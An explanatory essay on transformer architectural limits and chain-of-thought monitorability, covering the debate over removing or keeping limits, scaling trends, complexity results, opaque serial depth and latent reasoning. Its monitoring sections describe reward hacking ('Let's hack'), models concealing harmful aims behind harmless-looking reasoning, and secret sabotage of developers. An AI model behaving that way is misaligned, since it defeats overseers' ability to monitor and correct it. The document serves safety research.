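# Architectural limits on AI: whether to welcome or remove them when a slowdown also affects safety research

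## What the question asks and the terms it uses

An architectural limit is something an AI model cannot do, or can do only very inefficiently, because of the structure of its computation rather than a lack of data or computing power. Nearly all of the most capable language models share one structure, the transformer, so a limit built into it could cause a capability slowdown, a fall in the rate at which AI systems across the field gain general abilities. Some people who fear that AI will become dangerous before anyone can make it safe would welcome a slowdown. But safety researchers study capable models, test monitoring methods on them and use them as assistants, so a slowdown may also delay safety-relevant progress (advances in understanding, aligning, monitoring or evaluating AI systems). The question is whether people with that fear should look for architectural limits, publish them, remove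 them or leave them in place.

### A small case: multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer with no working. After ordinary training on 80,800 examples, a two-layer model got about 1% of the answers right, and a twelve-layer model did no better. Both got about 80% of the individual digits right. They learned the digits near the two ends of the answer but never the ones in the middle.

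A middle digit depends on many smaller products and the carries from them. The team found that the model failed because, under ordinary training, it had learned a solution that ignored most of these. When they added the running sum behind each digit as an extra training target, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy.

That diagnosis is useful both to people who want to predict what language models can do without writing out intermediate steps and to people who want the models to do more. Bai and colleagues published the cause, the fix and the code together, and said they expected later work to find a more general fix. Their funders included several with an interest in AI safety (OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grant, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Effective Ventures Foundation) and public science agencies in the United States and Canada.

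Multiplying four-digit numbers is harmless, and the repair works only for that task. But if the same methods had explained why models fail at planning over months, or at concealing what they are doing, the people who most want to know whether those failures will last would have much of what an engineer needs to remove them.

### How a transformer handles a sum

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are chunks such as words, pieces of words or digits. According to *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026), software first cuts the text into tokens. The model then converts each token into a list of numbers and calculates with these lists to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary. A selection rule picks one token, the software adds it to the end of the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

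The model passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer below. The leading models have around 100 layers, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. One run through the whole stack is called a forward pass and produces one token.

In 12 × 34, the units digit is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens digit comes from 2 × 3 plus 1 × 4, which makes 10, so it is 0 with 1 to carry. The hundreds digit is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4, so the answer is 408. A model that writes the answer from left to right, one digit at a time and without notes, has to produce the 4 first. To calculate the 4, it has to work out the carry within a single forward pass.

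Longer numbers make this much harder. If aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits of the two factors, numbered from the right starting at zero, we find the answer's digit in place k by adding every product aᵢ × bⱼ for which i + j = k, adding the carry from place k − 1, and keeping the last digit of the total. That carry depends on all the places further right, so with two four-digit numbers, the answer's fourth digit from the right already depends on ten of the sixteen digit products. Bai and colleagues made the task easier for their models by writing all numbers backwards, units first, but ordinary training still failed.

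A chain of thought avoids the problem. The model first writes 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the sum of the two, and finally the answer. Each written token becomes part of the input for the next forward pass, so no single pass has to do everything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes the written text as the model's working memory. Within a forward pass, numbers move only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result from a high layer can get back to a low one only if the model writes something down and reads it again.

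Developers adopted this technique to make models more capable. Astral Codex Ten remarks that it happened to be good for safety too, because people can read what the model writes. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use the term "opaque serial depth" for how much a model can work out between one readable step and the next.

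### What counts as an architectural limit

Models also fail because they lack resources such as data or chips. A model that has seen little Welsh writes poor Welsh, and more Welsh text will improve it. A company short of chips trains a smaller model than it would like. A shortage of money matters mostly because it limits data, chips and staff. The natural way to check whether a failure is architectural is to keep the design fixed and increase the supply of the missing resource. If the failure goes away at an affordable price, it was not architectural. If it persists, the cause may be the design or the training method.

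The multiplication result shows how easily a failure can be wrongly blamed on the architecture alone. A larger model failed just as badly as a small one, but the same small transformer succeeded once the training changed. In a second method, Bai and colleagues began with examples that included written working and deleted eight tokens of it at each round of training, until only question and answer remained. The model ended up at 100% with no written steps. A two-layer transformer can therefore represent the solution, but ordinary training does not reach it. Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the combination of training method and transformer. Their statement that scaling does not help is also weaker than it sounds, because they cite an earlier model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that levelled off at 95%.

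Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the diagnosis on different grounds. Wei laid out the digit products of two binary numbers on a grid and trained a network with only 321 parameters to update each cell repeatedly from its immediate neighbours. The network trained on numbers of up to six binary digits, then multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without an error in the tests. Wei concludes that the difficulty comes from the combination of representation and architecture, not from multiplication itself. The grid already contains every digit product, so Wei had done part of the work by hand. Still, transformers given the same grid failed on longer numbers, because they had learned each single update perfectly but could not repeat it reliably many times. An architectural limit therefore always depends on the task,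 how the task is represented, and how the model is trained.

Mathematical results provide firmer evidence. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that some problems appear to need many sequential steps, however much work is done in parallel. Certain planning problems are among them, if conjectures that most specialists believe are true. More training data cannot get around this limit, but more layers or a chain of thought can. However, these results describe what happens as problems grow without bound, and *Understanding LLM Failures* warns that they change with assumptions about numerical precision or the number of steps the model writes out. The paper also cautions that what an architecture could compute does not show what a trained model has learned, and that an observed failure does not prove that success is impossible.

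Some limitations have no known cause. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes a test in which 13 models had to solve problems while following instructions about their chain of thought, such as writing it only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. The leading models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. OpenAI welcomes this because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it. The company says that it does not know why the scores are low, and nobody has shown that the cause is architectural. It also says that it does not know whether the scores will stay low. Among the openly available models in the test, larger ones did somewhat better.

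### Four decisions

People who argue about whether to "work on" the limits of AI tend to treat several choices as one: whether to study a limit, whether to publish the findings, and whether to remove the limit or keep it on purpose. Different people make each of these choices.

| Decision | Who takes it | To pursue it | To avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study a limit | Independent researchers, laboratories, and funders through their grants | Find out what models fail at and why | Put the effort into other questions |
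| Publish the finding | The researcher or laboratory, sometimes the funder | Release the diagnosis, with or without a remedy | Keep it private, or share it with a few people |
| Remove the limit | Mainly laboratories, sometimes with methods from outside | Change the design or training so that the failure goes away | Do no work on a remedy, or shelve one |
| Keep the limit | Laboratories, or governments by rule | Stay with the limited design when a less limited one is available | Drop the limited design once another performs better |

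A developer keeps a limit when a remedy exists and the developer turns it down, accepting the loss of performance. A laboratory with no remedy has no such choice to make. Korbak and colleagues address this choice when they suggest that developers weigh whether to go ahead with a new architecture whose reasoning people cannot read. If developers do release such a model, the paper suggests they record the decision in its system card, the document that describes a model's properties and tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that developers "may want to avoid recurrent architectures", designs that feed the model's internal numbers back into it without first turning them into text.

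The choice between removing and keeping an architectural limit became a public issue in September 2026. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) summarises a report by the news site The Information, based on an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used such a loop in its new model Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it and argued that the model's reasoning could still be monitored. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) reports the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that regulation may be needed to prevent a race to the bottom among laboratories. A company that keeps a limit by itself gives up performance that its competitors can still have, whereas a government can impose the same rule on all of them.

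Publishing research on an architectural limit can help developers remove it, even if the researchers didn't intend that. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers including Pachocki (2026) reported that some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Overseers can treat this finding as a warning, but it also gives developers seeking better performance a list of changes to try. Researchers don't have to withhold such work entirely. They can, for example, publish a failure without the remedy. Funders face a similar choice earlier, when they decide which studies to pay for. Those who believe in differential technological development (slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones) will want to know which of the two a study would advance.

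### Who disagrees, and about what

For anyone who does not expect severe harm from AI, removing architectural limits is mostly ordinary engineering, a matter of finding what the models do badly and fixing it. The dispute matters mainly to people who take severe risk seriously. People react very differently even to the same measurements. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, discusses a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Some people in AI safety said the finding made them feel physically ill. Sceptics complained of missing data, or gave more weight to the company's fast-growing spending on computing power. The essayist wants humans to stay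 in control of AI development, by law if necessary, but also worries that fear of self-improving AI will lead to bans on useful research.

Among people who accept the risk, the answer depends a good deal on when they expect dangerous systems to arrive. Suppose an architectural limit delays those systems by three years. For someone who otherwise expects them in two years, the delay more than doubles the time left to prepare. Someone who otherwise expects them in thirty years gains only a tenth more time, and may care more that safety researchers will spend those three years working with weaker models. But people who expect dangerous systems very soon may also want the limit removed, because help from the strongest models may look like the only way to finish the safety work in time.

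Carlini argues in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* that nobody can name a clear limit on language models, and that people on all sides should keep wide margins of error. If he is right, we can only guess how long any particular limit will last and when dangerous systems would arrive without it.

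## How far architectural limits slow AI progress

An architectural limit slows progress only until developers find an affordable way around it. How long that takes depends partly on whether the limit is real. The evidence for a limit can be a proof, a measurement or a conjecture.

The most clearly proved limits are conditional results about the transformer's fixed number of layers. Measured limits are failures that researchers observe in existing models, such as losing track of a long puzzle, and their causes may be unknown. The best-known conjectured limit is the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills from experience after training, as an employee does in a new job. Nobody has proved that current designs rule out continual learning, and researchers have only begun to measure it.

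### Apple's puzzles

The most widely disputed measurement came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks, and a simulator checked every move. The paper mainly tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

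On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, both kinds scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure into the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, the model still failed at about the same point. They suggested that current approaches may be meeting fundamental barriers.

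*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that the model Claude Opus largely wrote, pointed out that Apple's team had wrongly marked models down for failing to solve river crossings that have no solution. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs of travellers when the boat holds three. The reply also argued that models cut their answers short to save space, even when they understand the puzzle. When asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded nearly every time.

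The river-crossing objection is decisive, but the one about length is weaker. At Lawsen's figure of ten tokens per move, the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models had room for 64,000. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the output limit, and that only a few trials asked the models to write a program instead. Such a program is also a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered one.

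Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached, so length was no longer a problem. The model still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together with a shared memory did worse, often moving back and forth without finishing. On river crossings that have a solution, the model solved puzzles with 100 pairs of travellers and a boat for four. It had more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work.

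A small, steady error rate can cause a sudden collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. It will finish a 31-move puzzle in 73% of attempts and a 255-move puzzle in 8%. If the error rate falls to 0.1% per move, the success rate on the longer puzzle rises to 77%. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) models compounding errors on the same four puzzles, and also considers how many moves are available at each step and how local their effects are. Compounding errors don't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before the 50th move with 12.

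Apple's team found a real weakness, but they did not show that the architecture causes it. They acknowledge that they could use most of the models only through the companies' interfaces and could not examine their internal components. The later tests don't cover the leading models of 2026 either. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, but a small model, Qwen3-4B, made it.

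### Three ways past a limit

Developers can get past a limit by working around it, by scaling up the same design, or by changing the design.

Workarounds have been the fastest way past architectural limits. Researchers described chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in writing, in 2022, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in writing. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of written reasoning, because laboratories also moved much of their effort to reasoning models.

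Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed 25 days later. They share the same underlying model, but R1 has extra training in written reasoning. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch's index and R1 scores 139.7, a difference equal to about a year of progress at the slower rate. R1 also scores higher than o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first two reasoning models, which came out only four months before R1.

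Much of the extra computing this workaround requires happens after training, because the model writes far more text for every answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models was worth ten times as much computing power in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but adds that these models cost substantially more to run. Tools can require less text when they fit the task. Lawsen's 15-disk program took under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list of 32,767 moves would take more than 300,000. External memory seems less dependable, since two copies of Gemini that shared one went in circles.

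Scaling up takes years and a great deal of money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power used for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates about fourfold and attributes most of the growth to spending, since hardware improvements give only about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year.

Gundlach and colleagues measured what extra computing power buys. They call a model's average error in predicting the next token its loss, L. Some of it, L₀, would remain however much computing power, C, the developer used. For the rest they found

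L − L₀ ∝ C^(−0.093).

Under that formula, halving the reducible part of the loss takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much computing power. Hoffmann and others (2022), using different data, found an exponent of 0.154, which lowers the factor to about 90. With computing power growing fourfold a year, the halving would take between three and five and a half years. Loss is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and by the Tower of Hanoi arithmetic, a modest gain in accuracy per step may make much longer tasks possible. But the multiplication experiments showed that scale doesn't fix every failure.

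A changed design can bring the largest gains, but it may take years to learn how large they are. Before the transformer appeared in 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both kinds and compared how much computing power each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much as a modern transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate that even an early kind of transformer used computing power 352 times as efficiently as an LSTM.

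The advantage was therefore much smaller at the scale where researchers usually try out new ideas. Researchers also didn't work out until 2022 how to divide computing power well between a larger transformer and more training data, which the same team estimates was worth another factor of 3.7. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a similar pattern in earlier research, where the largest advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

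### How much of the gain came from architecture

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could trace between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the move from LSTMs to transformers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) attributes about 20% of the gains over nine years to the transformer. The estimates differ largely because the 2024 paper compares the two designs at the same model size and amount of data, arriving at a factor of about seven, whereas Gundlach and colleagues let the factor grow with computing power. Their figure depends on a very long extrapolation, since their largest model had 29 million parameters.

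Since 2019, data seems to have mattered more than design, at least in small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Patel and Han trained small transformers using the public model designs and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes by a factor of 3.7. Every model was a transformer, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of switching to transformers, the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Patel and Han also think work on models was valuable mainly because it made very large training runs possible. That amounts to removing limits, though a small test of efficiency barely captures it.

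These results suggest that it is hard to judge how much the transformer limits progress today. In 2016, a laboratory using LSTMs could improve its models every year without knowing how much the architecture was holding it back, because most of the disadvantage appeared only at a scale nobody had reached. The transformer may have a similar hidden disadvantage, which developers would discover when someone builds a better architecture and trains it at full scale.

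### The trend to late 2026

Epoch's index gives the broadest picture of whether progress has slowed. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. By fitting all these values together, the method can compare models that never took the same test.

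In Epoch's table, the top score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025, and to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both periods show a gain of nearly 15 points a year, slightly above Epoch's fitted 14, with no sign of a plateau. The three reasoning models named earlier from Apple's study score between about 140 and 142. The leading models of 2026 score more than 20 points higher, so the number of disks at which models fail has probably risen too.

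An important weakness of the index as evidence about architectural limits is that it reduces performance to a single number, which can keep rising while one ability doesn't improve. A steady trend shows that no limit has yet held overall progress below its recent pace, but not how fast progress would have been without architectural limits.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same capability. They differ greatly, partly because they count different things. The largest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI.

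| Source | Reduction per year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | about 1.6 times | Public transformer recipes and datasets, 2019–2025, tested at small scale |
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1 times | Selected innovations, 2012–2023, extrapolated to large scale |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3 times | Pretraining of published models, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6 times | Computing power needed for a given capability score, mostly in pretraining |
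| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | The cheapest models to reach each capability level, 2023–2025, including training after pretraining |

MIRI's figures are for catching up with a capability level that somebody has already reached. This is easier than advancing the frontier, since a later developer can train a small model on a larger one's output. Both figures, 16 and 60, come from the same data. The 16 is the median across capability levels, and the 60 is a weighted average whose weights the author chose by judgement.

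Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates and arrives at about a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Its author suspects that better data accounts for much of the gain. If so, capabilities can keep rising for some time even if the architecture hardly changes.

### The sceptics' best case

Two well-known sceptics identify different limits. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that predicting text won't lead to human-level intelligence, because a system also needs a model of the physical world that it can use to plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need additional machinery for applying rules to symbols. Shojaee and colleagues cite his book *The Algebraic Mind* when they discuss models that fail to carry out a procedure they have been given.

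Scores are rising, so the sceptical case that best fits the 2026 evidence is about what developers have to do to raise them. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments where models practise using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argues that this approach would have no future if models were close to learning as people do. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that models have become much better at learning from few examples. He thinks developers have mostly given them more and better data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believes that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that an age of research follows, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

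Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, a direct test of continual learning in which models repeatedly play a complex board game called Earthborne Rangers. Epoch found little evidence that the models learned from experience. This matters because an ordinary benchmark can measure a skill without testing whether the model could have learned it by itself. But EBR-bench covers only one game, and the result doesn't identify the cause. Models can keep notes, and developers can train them further, so the missing ability may depend more on training than on the transformer architecture.

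Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what would happen if models needed millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. Its author expects data shortages to slow progress, but doubts they would stop it from accelerating once AI speeds up AI research.

The sceptics' case would be much stronger if several new generations of models kept gaining on the index but stayed flat on EBR-bench, even with good note-keeping tools. It would also help if teaching a model its hundredth occupation cost about as much as teaching it the tenth. But to show that the limit slows AI as a whole, the sceptics would need growth on the index to fall well below 14 points a year while spending on computing power and data kept rising, which had not happened by mid-2026.

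### More spending or one discovery

How long AI systems lack an ability depends on whether developers can achieve it gradually by spending more on computing power and data, or must first discover something new. If each improvement takes several times as much computing power or data as the one before, progress slows as money, chips or electricity run short, and only the richest laboratories can continue. Outsiders could foresee much of this slowdown from company budgets and plans for data centres. Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on computing power, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may also slow algorithmic progress, because the largest algorithmic gains appeared only at scale.

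The slowdown would look different if an ability depended on a single missing discovery. The ability might barely improve for years and then arrive at several laboratories within months. Written reasoning came close to this pattern, as the quick step from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 shows. The transformer was a mixed case, since it began with one invention but most of its advantage came only after years of rising spending.

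It is still unclear how long the lack of continual learning will limit AI models. If they need a new set of practice environments for every occupation, costs will rise with each one and the delay could be long. But someone may find a training method that lets models learn from ordinary use, in which case past scores on EBR-bench would be almost no help in predicting when the limit will end.

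## How a limit on hidden computation keeps AI reasoning readable

Much of the safety benefit of written reasoning depends on the limit to how much a transformer can work out without writing. A model that could do all its reasoning inside one forward pass would not need to write any of it down.

### Why layers limit the number of steps

Each layer of a transformer uses attention to add information from earlier tokens to each token's list of numbers, then processes each list separately with a small network. It does this for every token in the text at the same time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares layers to the stages of a circuit in which many components work side by side. A model with 100 layers has 100 stages, and making it wider lets it do more at each stage without adding stages.

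Suppose a prompt lists a thousand towns, each with a single one-way road to another town, and asks where a driver will be after taking 512 roads. Following the roads one at a time takes 512 steps. A faster method first works out where two roads lead from every town, then uses those results to work out where four roads lead, then eight, and reaches 512 in nine rounds. Attention suits this method because it can look up all the towns at once. But each doubling of the journey adds another round, and the model has a fixed number of layers to do the rounds in, so with enough towns and a long enough journey it runs out of layers.

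With a chain of thought, the model can write down each town as the driver reaches it. Each forward pass then has to look up only one road, so a longer journey needs more text but no more layers.

### What the theorems prove

Researchers prove such limits by comparing transformers with idealised circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, provided that the number of components grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that earlier work had proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it must answer immediately.

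Several simple-looking tasks probably lie outside that class. One is simulating any finite-state machine, a device that has a few states and changes state as it reads each symbol. Someone following a ball under five cups while another person swaps them is simulating such a machine. Others are solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another along one-way links.

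Most specialists believe that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes these tasks belong to, but nobody has proved it, which is why the claim needs the word "probably". *Let Me Think!* (2025) therefore presents the theorem only as evidence that transformers cannot tell directly whether two points in a network are connected.

Making the model wider would hardly help. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a transformer of fixed depth would probably need a width that grows faster than any polynomial in the input's length to get beyond TC⁰. But a transformer can solve the one-way network problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length, as the number of rounds does in the doubling method.

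Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a chain of thought adds, depending on its length.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Any finite-state machine |
| About n² | Whether one point in a one-way network leads to another |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

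The proofs rely on a transformer's ability to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t tokens. They assume an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard transformer design. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) describes a similar 2024 result, that T written steps are enough to simulate any circuit with T components. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that even slightly more steps let transformers solve problems they could not solve before. However, Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be impractical.

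The theorems don't establish how long a problem must be before a real model has to start writing. Hard problems need many steps in sequence, but the theorems don't establish that those steps must be text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer, which runs its layers repeatedly before writing anything, can match any deterministic chain-of-thought computation using as many repetitions as the chain has steps.

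### From written steps to monitoring

Developers have chosen text as the way for today's transformers to carry out long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argue that this gives overseers a chance to monitor that reasoning, because on a sufficiently hard task the model has to keep intermediate results in its chain of thought. The model learned language from human writing, so by default it uses words much as people do. An overseer, usually another AI system, can read the text and flag suspicious reasoning before the model acts. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly sabotaging its developers' work, would take enough planning for the model to need written reasoning.

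Monitors have caught models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. But it's unclear whether those models needed to write that down or just tended to. Korbak and colleagues consider a tendency weaker protection than a need, since further training could remove the tendency without making the model less capable.

The argument has two gaps. The first is that a model may write down only part of its reasoning. In the example of the towns, the model has to record where the driver is, but not its reason for sending the driver to the destination. The text can therefore show harmless-looking steps while a harmful aim stays in the model's internal numbers.

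The other gap is that a model can do easy tasks without writing out its reasoning. Some harmful actions take little thought, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important decisions. As models become able to do more in a single forward pass, more tasks become easy enough for them to do without written reasoning.

Protecting readable reasoning may also hurt safety. Korbak and colleagues think that training a model directly on its reasoning might make it much better aligned, even if the reasoning then became a less reliable guide to what the model was doing. A rule that always preserved today's chains of thought would rule out such training.

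### Measuring hidden computation

To measure how much a model can work out silently, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break its computation into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as adding or multiplying. Counting layers isn't enough, because layers differ and engineers don't agree on what counts as one. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums added together. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

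To define opaque serial depth, they mark the points in a computation that people can read, normally the input and output tokens. For each readable point u, they consider every circuit C that calculates u from other readable points and has a reasonable number of components. The definition is then

opaque serial depth = max over u of (min over C of the longest path in C).

The minimum ensures that writing the same calculation inefficiently doesn't add to the measured depth. The maximum picks out the longest stretch of hidden computation.

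Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights in parallel (1 step), adds them (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 4.
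- The output unit multiplies four numbers and adds them, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the network runs its second hidden layer k times before producing an output, the depth becomes 2 + 4k + 3, so ten repetitions give 45 steps without adding weights. If we run the whole original network ten times and can read its output after each run, it performs 90 steps in sequence, but the opaque serial depth is still 9. A chain of thought has the same effect on a much larger scale.

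For Google's openly available Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these upper bounds by hand:

| Model | Bound for a text of T tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The number in each name is roughly the model's parameter count in billions. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds 8 to 20 steps.

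The true depths may be much lower. Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, found a bound of 1,954 for the smallest model by allowing more complicated basic operations and arranging the calculation more efficiently. Comparisons between models therefore mean little unless all the figures come from the same method.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates bounds automatically. They applied it to a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This model had 64 experts per layer and used eight for each token, and about 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters were active for any one token. The program gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B.

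They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are likely to have lower depth than ordinary ones. This is plausible, because extra experts run in parallel and add parameters without adding steps. But the models they compared also differed in text length and number of layers. They gave the mixture-of-experts model 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, and measured Gemma at its maximum length. The difference in length matters little, since by the hand formula a text of 512 tokens would lower Gemma's bound by only 128. The number of layers matters much more, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the experts.

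Depth has grown slowly in open models. Redwood Research finds that it rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training computation grows fivefold a year and active parameters grow with its square root, depth grows by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, each year and doubles in three to four years. A developer could get the same doubling immediately by running every layer twice.

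The measure is a flawed warning sign for monitoring. According to Redwood Research, one repeated routine for rescaling numbers contributes 12,200 steps in the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The routine handles only 16 numbers at a time and contains nothing learned in training, so it could hardly carry out a hidden plan. A low figure can also give false comfort, because someone has to decide which points count as readable. Redwood Research's version counts a chain of thought as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish, so that developers can calculate the depth before training begins. A low figure therefore means that a model has to write during long reasoning, but people may still be unable to follow what it writes.

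### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning lets a model reason without writing out its steps. The best-known method is Coconut, which Hao and others at Meta published in 2024. At the end of a forward pass, Coconut feeds the model's final list of numbers back into the first layer as the next input, instead of using it to choose a token. The model returns to ordinary text to give its answer.

One advantage of latent reasoning is that it can pass far more information from one step to the next. Gemma 3 1B chooses from 262,144 tokens, so each choice carries at most 18 bits. The list of numbers behind that choice has 1,152 entries of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits in all. A model can't use all of that capacity, but using part of it can be enough to save work. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes an experiment with latent reasoning on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The model performed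 about as well as it did with written reasoning, using between a tenth and a third as many steps.

Overseers no longer have text to read between the question and the answer. They can still convert each list of numbers into the nearest tokens, but *Reflections on Neuralese* points out that the lists are useful because they hold information that this conversion discards. Many of the lists may not correspond to any short phrase in a human language, and nobody has paired examples from which to learn a translation.

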